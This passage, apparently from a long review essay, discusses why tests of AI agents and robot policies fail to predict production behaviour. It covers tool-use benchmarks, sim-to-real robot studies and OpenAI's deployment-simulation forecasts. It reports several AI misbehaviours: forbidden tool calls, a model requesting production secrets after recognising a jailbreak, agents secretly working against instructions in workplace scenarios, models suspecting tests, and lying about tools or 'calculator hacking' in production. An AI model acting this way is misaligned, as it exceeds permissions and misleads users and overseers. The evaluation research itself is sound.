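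A refusal that follows a forbidden call isn't necessarily hypocritical. The tools run before the final message, so a model may look up records and then decline to pass them on because of what they contain. Of the 219 runs, 167 involved a single forbidden call, which fits this explanation and a worse one equally well. In either case, the lookup would already have happened in production.

Cartagena and Teixeira are cautious about Claude's high scores because Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Counting only those runs may overcorrect, because most of the domains forbade any call to a data tool, so a run that contains a call is likely to contain a violation. Making no call was also often the right response to an improper request. To distinguish good judgement from reluctance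 to use tools, we would need to know how readily each model used its tools on legitimate requests.

The correction does explain DeepSeek's odd result. The model called tools less often when the prompt encouraged it to call them more, and excluding the runs without tool calls removes most of its apparent improvement.

Every run included tools, so the benchmark doesn't show whether adding tools made the models behave worse. It does show that an evaluator who reads only the text will miss many forbidden actions. A few sentences at the end of the system prompt changed the rate of safe runs by 21 to 57 percentage points with the tools unchanged, which is again an effect of input.

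The researchers also ran each case with software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than roughly 10 points. Blocking lets evaluators test dangerous actions by counting attempts without letting them succeed. But a model's beliefs about such barriers can affect what it attempts. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and said it would not help bypass security, but then requested four production secrets anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether they were released. The software blocked the requests, but without those controls the model would have obtained the secrets.

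### The same code with and without memory

The bank and the GAP benchmark vary or record which tools an agent uses. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what an action does.

The agents that May and colleagues study act by writing short Python programs, which can call tools. After a program runs, its variables survive to the agent's next turn in what they call a persistent runtime and disappear in a stateless one. If a program saves a list of inspected items, the agent can therefore use that list on its next turn only in the persistent runtime. The task itself doesn't reset in either runtime.

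In the main task, the agent chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and it must use a tool to learn the items' weights and values. May and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples from the persistent runtime and another on examples from the stateless one. They then tested both copies in both runtimes on the same 25 problems. They also varied how many tool calls a single program could make. They scored each solution as a share of the best possible value.

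| Trained in | Deployed in | Up to 80 calls per turn | Up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With up to 80 calls per turn, the agent that relied on its variables persisting could repeat the whole inspection in one turn whenever it lost them. It still did fairly well, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens as the matched agent. With up to 25 calls per turn, it got stuck in a loop in which the limit stopped the inspection partway, the reset erased the partial list, and the agent started over. On average, it inspected items 681 times per problem but saw only about 26 different ones, and it ran out of turns on 23 of the 25 problems.

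An evaluator who tested this agent only with the looser limit would conclude that the change of runtime had substantial but tolerable drawbacks. A mismatch can also do harm when it gives the agent a feature one would expect to be safe to add. The agent trained without persistent variables scored worse when it received them (0.23 against 0.51).

The comparison also changes the prompt, because each runtime comes with its own instructions and worked examples. May and colleagues partly separated the effects of runtime and prompt by letting variables survive an interrupted turn without changing the prompt. This recovered only 17% of the lost quality, with an interval from 1% to 36%. Telling the agent which variables had survived made it restart less often but did not improve its final answers. Much of the loss seems to come from the prompt or from habits the agent learned in training.

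The collapse also depends on the task. It recurred when the researchers retrained two other base models on the item problem, but they did not detect it in a navigation task or a rule-finding task, where programs seldom reached the limit. The scores measure wasted work. An agent that repeated payments every time it lost its records would be more serious, but the researchers did not test one.

### Adding tools to a desktop agent

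More tools can also help. OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, that an agent does by clicking and typing. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) kept 361 of these tasks and added 158 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to other software. With these tools, an agent could install an extension in a code editor with one call instead of at least four steps.

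With 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3% of the tasks by clicking and typing and 20.4% with the tools available. Claude 4 Sonnet, with 50 steps, went from 40.1% to 43.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest gain at 15 steps, from 7.4% to 20.5%. Its rate rose from 6.3% to 24.9% on tasks for which reviewers had identified a helpful tool, but only from 9.8% to 9.9% on the rest, as one would expect if the tools caused the improvement.

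A test that omits tools available in production can therefore understate an agent's competence, and by very different amounts for different models, so models may rank differently once they have the tools. The gains may somewhat overstate the benefit of tools, though, because Jia and colleagues produced 72 of the candidate tools by having o3 write programs that solved the benchmark's own tasks. They then removed the tools that were useful for only one task.

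By default, the agent saw only the tools relevant to the application it was using. When the researchers listed all 158 tools at once, Gemini's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the order of the tool descriptions changed the rate to 22.7%. An evaluator who wants to match production therefore has to copy both its tools and how it presents them.

These experiments provide little evidence about giving agents new powers, because most of the added tools are shortcuts to effects the agent could already produce. An agent that can click through a menu, for example, can already install an extension. The test therefore covered nearly all the same classes of effect before the tools were added. Giving an agent credentials for a database it could not reach before would add a new power, and the closest experiments have come to this so far is the simulated bank.

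### Changing the inputs and leaving the tools alone

The rival explanation, input shift, also has strong experimental support. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* reports error rates from *Lost in Execution*, a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues that gave models tool-calling requests in several languages and kept the tools the same. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. In the typical error, the model understood the request and chose the correct tool but filled in a value in the user's language where the software expected English.

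This failure is probably easier to repair than a missing action. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples substantially reduced it. Translating the tool descriptions instead of the request had a smaller effect in *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents for Southeast Asian languages. The average success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the descriptions changed from English to a mixture of five languages, although the tools still did the same things.

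Language can affect safety as well as accuracy. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help, and a tool for fetching the page. The models fetched it 46.9% of the time for requests in English and 67.4% of the time on average for six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo. A general increase in tool use does not explain the difference, because four commercial models fetched pages for harmless requests about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, while their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%.

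The smallest models gave harmful answers less frequently after the page was fetched, often because they misunderstood the request or could not write a usable reply. An evaluator who looked only at the answers might mistake this incompetence for caution.

The reward disturbances, the most damaging that Zhou and colleagues tested, involve how an agent reads information about its tools. The agent chooses between the correct tool and a decoy whose name ends in something like "Fast" or "Budget". Agents often picked the decoy even when its description listed a higher cost. This result doesn't cleanly support either of the two explanations, because the disturbances change both the list of tools and the text about them.

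The next most damaging disturbance was an error message in reply to the first call. When one of the smaller models failed to recover, it made a wrong second call roughly half the time and otherwise gave up and told the user to try again later. Nothing behind the tool had changed, so the error counts as an input shift by the rule given earlier. In most of the families tested, larger models were no more robust to either disturbance, but the largest had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

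*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) ran a similar comparison on seven models, with more than 15,000 test cases, and got a different ranking. Disturbed tool outputs were the main source of failure, ahead of changes to the tool descriptions, the user's request and the runtime. The two benchmarks sort their disturbances differently, and each team chose how severe to make them, so neither ranking settles which causes matter most in production.

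The same problem affects any comparison between the studies in this section. Switching from English to Chinese is a large change of input, but a shop whose staff all write in English will never encounter it. Adding a transfer tool is a large change of tools. An experiment measures how much damage a change does when it occurs, but the strong form of the claim also depends on how often each change occurs.

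### What scenario searches can find

Some of the most alarming examples of agent misbehaviour come from a different method. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes case studies of models acting as agents in fictional workplaces, with broad access to files, code and messages. The researchers imagined situations in which a failure would matter and ran them with Petri, a program that audits models in simulated deployments, then read the transcripts and kept the most revealing ones. In some runs models worked against their instructions, sometimes secretly, and in others they helped a user do something wrong.

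A search like this is a good way to show that a failure is possible. An agent that could only answer questions couldn't have done much of this, so the case studies illustrate what a well-equipped test can find. But they don't show that the tools caused the behaviour. The researchers did not run the same workplace scenarios with fewer tools, so the pressure in the story, the instructions, or the model's own dispositions might explain the result equally well.

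There are other reasons to interpret the frequencies cautiously. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, and no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%. They developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for scenarios in which it fails. Some models also remarked that the situation might be a test.

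The report contains one controlled experiment, in which a model labelled transcripts of another model's behaviour. The researchers kept the transcript fixed and changed a sentence about how the labels would be used. This changed how often several models gave a wrong label. That is good evidence that the sentence affected the error rate, but the experiment varied an input, and the labelling task involved no tools.

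To learn what the tools contributed, researchers could repeat a workplace scenario after removing, for example, the agent's permission to edit files. Since the agent could no longer make edits, they would learn most from what it did instead, such as refusing openly, complying, or looking for another way to achieve the same goal.

### Crossing inputs with tools

Separating the two explanations requires varying the inputs and the tools in the same experiment. The shop's coding agent receives either the evaluators' own requests (the old inputs) or requests recorded in production (the new inputs). It has either the sandbox's tools (the old tools) or production's tools (the new tools), which include the hosting credential but are connected to disposable copies of the database and its backups. This gives four combinations, which statisticians call a 2×2 factorial design.

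| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | F₀₀ (the original test) | F₀₁ |
| New inputs | F₁₀ | F₁₁ (closest to production) |

Here F is the failure rate in each cell. The difference between the test and production then divides exactly into three parts:

F₁₁ − F₀₀ = (F₁₀ − F₀₀) + (F₀₁ − F₀₀) + (F₁₁ − F₁₀ − F₀₁ + F₀₀).

The first part is the effect of the new inputs alone, and the second is the effect of the new tools alone. The third is their interaction, the additional failures that occur only when both are present.

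Yu and colleagues' figures for Mistral show how large an interaction can be. This calculation treats plain requests as the old inputs and arithmetic requests as the new ones, and assumes that forbidden advice and forbidden transfers are comparable. Without tools, the rates are 0% for plain requests and 18% for arithmetic requests. With tools, they are 0% and 57%. The new wording alone adds 18 points, the tools alone add nothing, and the interaction adds 39. With 50 requests per cell, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 17 points either side of 39.

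How many of the 57 points are attributed to the tools depends on which change comes first. If one adds the tools and then changes the wording, the tools account for none of the points. If one changes the wording first, they account for 39. Neither order is more correct, so where the interaction is large, there is no single answer to whether tools or inputs cause more failures. An evaluator can still use the design to learn which remedy would work. In this example, either removing the tool or rewording the requests would have prevented most of the violations.

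All four cells of this design need the same measure of failure, which the bank experiment lacked. The cells with old tools can't contain harms that need a new tool, so part of the tools' measured effect will again follow by definition. Adding runs in which the prompt lists the new tools but they aren't connected to anything, as suggested earlier, would show whether the agent with old tools lacked only the means to cause those harms.

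An agent's inputs also depend on its tools. Staff ask an agent to restore last night's backup because they know it can. The same request will fail in the old sandbox because the job is impossible there, and an evaluator should count such failures separately from harmful ones.

Several studies from 2026 come close to this design:

- *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) asks a model the same question with and without a tool it doesn't need. It also includes questions for which the tool is relevant, but only with the tool present, so one of the four cells is empty.
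- *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) gives models data in their instructions and finds that the mere presence of a search tool leads many of them to ignore it. It then tries eight combinations of instructions as a remedy, but varies them with the tool in place.
- *The Troy Moment* (2026) compares a narrow and an open set of tools under one instruction, and separately compares two instructions. One model made forbidden edits only with the open set, but there were just seven episodes of each kind.
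- *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) switches three tools on and off in all eight combinations, for agents that translate mathematics into a computer-checkable language. Its design varies only the tools.

None of these experiments crosses a test's inputs and tools with those of a live deployment. Doing so would require recorded production requests, which are harder to obtain because they often contain customers' data, and a safe copy of every production tool. Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, since Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in fees for more than 17,000 runs.

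## Experiments that run the same robot policies in simulation and in reality

Robotics researchers already run the same policy on a physical robot and in a simulator and count how often it succeeds in each, a comparison that is missing for software agents. If they scan the room and load the scan into the simulator, the walls, obstacles, starting points and goals are the same in both places. The remaining differences are mainly in what the sensors report and what the commands do. The researchers can then correct one of these differences in the simulator and repeat the simulated runs without repeating the real ones.

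### A room and its scanned copy

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether results from a navigation competition in a simulator called Habitat would hold on a real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot. The policy had to reach a point given by its distance and direction. Its four commands were turn left 30 degrees, turn right 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres, and stop. An episode succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

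The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three arrangements and scanned each one with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. They trained nine navigation models entirely in simulation, varying the sensors and the simulator settings. In each arrangement, each model made each of five trips three times in the lab and three times in simulation. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and there were as many simulated ones. The same code controlled the real and simulated robots, apart from one line.

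To measure agreement, they calculated a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation. If sᵢ is model i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the models, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value of 1 means that the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated and real scores have little or no linear relationship. The coefficient measures whether differences between models in simulation persist in reality, not whether the scores match. A simulator that overstated every model's success rate by 30 points would still have an SRCC of 1, although the gap G defined earlier would be 30 points for each model.

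With the competition's settings, the SRCC for success was 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The SRCC was 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models still ranked in a different order in reality than in simulation.

One cause was that Habitat let a simulated robot slide along a wall after driving into it, as many video-game engines do. The models learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, which the real robot could not do because its bump sensors made it stop on contact. Habitat also measured each step in a straight line, so some recorded paths appeared to cut through walls and were shorter than the shortest possible route.

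Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of sliding (on or off) and actuation noise (11 levels), which is random error in how far the robot moves or turns. The best combination had sliding off and no noise. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and only five pairs of models changed order. The competition's settings already had no actuation noise, so turning off sliding accounts for the whole improvement.

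Sliding is an altered action if we identify actions by name, because the policy sends the same "forward" command in simulation and in reality. It is an extra action if we identify actions by effect, because the simulated robot could get past an obstacle in a way that the real one couldn't. The coding agent's missing hosting credential is the opposite case, since it removes an action from the test. The experiment is good evidence that a difference in actions can ruin a test's predictions, but it doesn't show how much a missing action harms them.

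### How much the 0.844 can bear

The researchers chose the settings using the same nine models that they used to calculate the final correlation, so 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic. Models left out of the search would have given a fairer estimate. With only nine models, both correlations are also imprecise. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. Still, the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke of the search, since the simulated robots were visibly sliding around obstacles.

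Kadian and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously on the robot. The three models trained with sliding on had an average real path score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained with it off. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise, so this comparison doesn't show that sliding is harmless in training, though it suggests that sliding distorted the test more than it damaged the models.

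Another odd result is that the simulator predicted real performance best without actuation noise, even though no robot moves exactly as commanded and the noise model came from motion-capture measurements of a LoCoBot. The researchers suspect that the noise model did not match conditions in their lab, which would mean that a detailed but inaccurate model of an action's effects can be worse than a crude one.

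Input fidelity also mattered. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%. The drop probably came mostly from changes in what the robot saw, although holes in a scan may also change where a simulated robot can drive.

In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020) compared how movement noise and sensor noise affect robot navigation. Because of the pandemic, they used a second, noisier simulator as a stand-in for reality. A model trained without noise had a path score of 0.84 in a noise-free simulation of the lab. Movement noise lowered the score to 0.56, and sensor noise lowered it to 0.04.

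They also tried to correct each difference using 5,000 recorded steps from the noisy environment. For movement, they trained a small network to predict the distance between where the robot would end up and where the clean simulator would place it, then trained the policy in the corrected simulator. For vision, they trained another network to make noisy images look like clean ones. The table shows the average path score when both kinds of noise were present.

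| | Movement not repaired | Movement repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Vision not repaired | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Vision repaired | 0.42 | 0.62 |

This experiment applies the 2×2 design described earlier to remedies. Repairing movement did not help while the robot could hardly see, but it added 0.20 once vision worked. Inputs mattered more in this experiment, though it is uncertain how far that generalises because the researchers chose the noise levels. They based the movement noise on measurements of a real robot and the camera noise on standard mathematical models, which may be harsher than a real camera.

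### A correlation that changed sign

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) found a larger improvement, but one that is harder to interpret. The study compared five pre-trained visual representations, which are networks that condense a camera image into a list of numbers for a robot's policy to use. It scored them on CortexBench, an existing collection of simulated tasks, and on four tasks with real robots: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.475, so representations that scored higher on CortexBench tended to score lower on real robots. The correlation was 0.895 when the researchers instead used simulations they had built to mirror the real setup.

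They changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of actions. The new simulations used the same number of demonstrations as the real experiments, and the last saved version of each policy instead of the best one. The simulations also modelled the actual robots and camera positions, whereas the drawer task in CortexBench involved a different robot. Any of these changes could have produced much of the improvement. The researchers did not carefully tune the simulated robots' movements to match the real ones, so the improvement probably did not come mainly from a closer match between the effects of actions in simulation and in reality.

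Silwal and colleagues also compared different policies, training one on real demonstrations for the robot and another on simulated demonstrations for the simulator. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a more recent method for evaluating robots in simulation, pairs separately trained policies in the same way. When Silwal and colleagues moved their simulation-trained policies onto the real arm, success rates fell to zero, from 80–97% for reaching a position and from 70–87% for picking up the bottle. A simulator can therefore help choose between training methods even if the policies trained in it fail on the robot.

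The correlation of 0.895 also pools easy and hard tasks. Reaching was easy and pushing was hard in both simulation and reality, which raises the correlation regardless of which representation is better. The correlations for individual tasks, calculated from the published success rates, are between about 0.66 and 0.80.

### Separating control from appearance

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating actions from inputs. They took policies trained on real data and ran them in SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two kinds of robot arm.

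To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated hand strayed from the real hand's path. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimize this error, a procedure called system identification. A replayed grasp that had picked up a Coke can in reality missed it in simulation with the original settings but succeeded with the adjusted ones. To make the simulation look like the real scene, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

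Li and colleagues considered the Pearson correlation insufficient, because it can change a great deal when several policies have nearly equal real scores. They added a measure called the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ),

where N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the worst ranking mistake that involves it, measured by the difference in real performance. Zero is a perfect score, and confusing two policies that are almost equally good costs little.

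| Task | Simulator setting | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | Control matched | 0.031 |
| Pick up a can | Control somewhat wrong | 0.070 |
| Pick up a can | Control more wrong | 0.100 |
| Open or close a drawer | Background, drawer and arm matched | 0.050 |
| Open or close a drawer | Nothing matched | 0.087 |
| Open or close a drawer | Background and drawer matched, arm not | 0.142 |

Both kinds of mismatch made the rankings worse, but the table doesn't show which matters more, because its two halves cover different tasks and there is no common scale for how wrong each setting was. Matching only part of the scene gave a worse ranking than matching none of it, perhaps because the policies handled the inconsistent image poorly. The exact weight and friction of objects mattered less. Changing them moved success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still predicted the real results well.

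The policy Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to this change than another policy was, which confirmed the weakness to input shift seen in simulation.

They also tested an alternative to matching called domain randomisation, which randomly varies lighting, textures, camera position and the like in the hope that reality will resemble one of the variations. Dynamics randomisation does the same for properties such as friction, mass and damping. Developers mostly use these methods to train robust policies, and Truong and colleagues note that the range is hard to choose because too wide a range makes the task very hard to learn and too narrow a range doesn't close the gap between simulation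 and reality. For evaluation, averaging over randomised scenes gave a correlation of 0.778 with real-world results, compared with 0.924 for matched scenes. Randomisation can vary how far a command moves the arm, but it can't add a command that the designers left out.

*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied control and lighting on one platform, entirely in simulation. Earlier simulators usually let a robot glide to its next position. Wang and colleagues added a controller that made a simulated humanoid walk, so it could also fall. A model trained on gliding completed 21.3% of its routes in unfamiliar buildings when it glided and 13.5% when it had to walk. In dim light, the success rate of a version trained on walking dropped only from 18.8% to 17.4%, but that of NaVid, a model with no depth sensor, dropped from 22.4% to 10.0%.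 Whether actions or inputs matter more therefore depends partly on the agent.

Walking also shakes the camera, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate the two. An altered action early in an episode may also look like an input shift by the end. *Physical AI* (2026), which divides the gap into four parts much like those described earlier, explains that an early mistake can put a robot in a state that its training never covered, where its next action is even worse.

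### Newer simulators and learned world models

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for evaluating vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulator's default arm control followed real movements poorly, so they fitted 14 values for the friction and inertia of the joints to three recorded movements. They considered the rendered images good enough without such corrections. In nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs, they found that simulated results correlated strongly with real ones. Control may have been a larger problem than the images in that simulator, but rerunning the policies with the default control would test this more directly.

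A published correlation between simulated and real results may not hold for other policies or robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm using five newer policies. The average correlation was 0.785 for REALM but 0.402 for SIMPLER, far below the 0.924 that Li and colleagues had found. The real arm was of a different kind from the two for which Li and colleagues had calibrated SIMPLER, so this isn't quite a failed replication.

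The same study found that, on the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies' performance most, followed by changes in layout, while changes in lighting and image quality hurt it least. Only REALM reproduced this pattern. In another simulator, VLA-Arena, changes in layout appeared much more harmful than unfamiliar objects, so a developer who relied on it might have fixed the wrong weakness.

Other teams have found strong agreement too, though often with few policies:

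- *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator whose arms follow recorded movements to within millimetres. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with real ones, and the report warns that a high score in a less predictive simulator may only reflect how well a policy exploits it.
- *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) used a single-blind test, in which the person running the real trials did not know the simulated results. The two agreed well in 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated ones, but for only four versions of a grasping policy.
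- *DREAM* (2026) ran the same policies on a robot and in a reconstruction of its surroundings, and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. These come from only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated scores would produce a correlation as strong as 0.98, positive or negative, about one time in eight.

The reconstruction in *DREAM* ranked the policies correctly but mostly understated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. A developer can still use it to choose between policies, but whether to release a policy depends on its actual failure rate.

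Some evaluators now replace the physics simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot trials, with a correlation of 0.989. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing time on a high-end graphics processor. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high.

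A world model resembles the tool simulators that evaluators use for software agents, since both generate a plausible response to an action. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that a world model lacks the explicit guarantees about physics that a conventional simulator provides. It learns the effects of actions from recorded examples, so it is probably least reliable for actions that are rare or absent in them. A high correlation on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this problem.

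### Choosing what counts as an action

A robot's designers also choose its action space, which is what the policy's commands control. The commands could set the force or speed of each joint, or the position of the hand, and ordinary control software would turn them into motor currents. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues trained 250 agents in simulation with 13 action spaces and tested the best ones on a real arm. The choice of action space affected both how well the agents learned and how well they transferred to the real arm.

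The team matched the simulator to the real arm where it could, but one difference remained. The real arm had a rate limiter, which softened any command that would have made it move too abruptly. When the researchers added the limiter to the simulator, the agents learned much less well, so the researchers chose to leave it out. The real arm therefore softened abrupt commands that the simulated arm carried out unchanged.

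Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, extended this work to policies that rely on a camera. They compared four action spaces on a real arm that had to pick up or push a block, and commands that set the speed of each joint worked best, as they had for Aljalbout and colleagues. But Azimi and colleagues also scaled these commands down on the real arm, so that in the picking task the same policy output produced only a fifth of the commanded speed that it did in simulation. Altering an action doesn't necessarily ruin transfer, especially if the designers know about the change and can tune it on the real machine.

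### From robots to software agents

Much of this method would work for software. A company could run several versions of its agent in both the sandbox and staging, then correlate the two sets of scores. It could also replay recorded commands in the sandbox and compare the resulting system state with the recorded one, as Li and colleagues did with their robot arm. For the shop's coding agent, replaying a table deletion and checking again after the next rebuild would reveal the mismatch. The sliding robots are also a reason to look for convenient extra actions, such as the shop sandbox's reset command, whenever nearly every agent scores close to 100%.

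The robot experiments are much less informative about missing actions, because a robot's body largely fixes what it can do, whereas a language model can start using a new tool as soon as the prompt describes it. The policies that Azimi and colleagues trained to pick up a block output eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper, so they cannot command a ninth motor. In *From Video Game to Real Robot* (2019), Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues had to retrain part of an agent's network to move it from a game to a robot with different actions.

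Robot simulations can still leave out the effects of some actions. A real arm that strikes a table might break the table or itself, but a simulated one damages nothing. Researchers also try to prevent such damage in their real trials. Kadian and colleagues limited each episode to 40 collisions to protect the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues ran a safety controller on the real arm. We can therefore learn little from the resulting success rates about rare and expensive accidents, which are the main worry with the coding agent's hosting credential.

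Calibration also lasts longer for a robot than for a software agent. The friction in an arm's joints changes slowly, so a team that has measured it can use the result for many policies. A software agent's tools and permissions can change from week to week, and each change may make an earlier comparison with production out of date. Replaying old commands wouldn't reveal the problem if the company had just added the hosting credential, because no recorded command would have used it.

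## Forecasts made before release and checked against production traffic

A company that releases a language model can check its tests much as the robotics teams did, by measuring the same behaviour before release and in production. OpenAI did this in 2026 for several models in its GPT-5 series, and also estimated how much of each forecasting error came from a change in users' conversations and how much from the test environment. That estimate is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the strong claim directly, although "environment" here covers more than affordances.

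### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on conversations with the model it will soon replace. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. They call the remaining text the prefix, and have the new model write the next reply.

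A grader, another language model with written instructions, then checks each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours and labels any it finds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often X will misbehave in that way. After release, the same grader labels a sample of X's real replies. The grader makes mistakes, but it should make similar ones both times, so many will cancel out when the researchers compare the two rates.

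For each kind of misbehaviour, the forecast of GPT-5.4's rate in production was its rate when answering prefixes from the deployment of GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and around 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT has some tools, such as a web browser, but the main results mostly cover chat.

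Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour are kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or avoiding work, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned, or asking the user for needless confirmation. All of them are rare. The most common for GPT-5.4 was inventing facts, which the grader found in 322 of every 100,000 replies.

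The method simulates only one reply, so it does not capture how users adapt to a new model over a conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so across three releases the researchers could compare it with deployment simulation on 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

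This comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, and a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot.

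Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 is therefore wrong by a factor of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5×, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Like the correlation for the pooled robot tasks, this makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

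Beating that simple forecast was the first of three hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance, and it failed. They scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies with the label among N real ones. A lower score means that the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours have the most influence on this average, and three categories largely decided it.

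| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but its other two predictions were badly wrong. If the study had left out invented facts, the simulation would have come out ahead on average.

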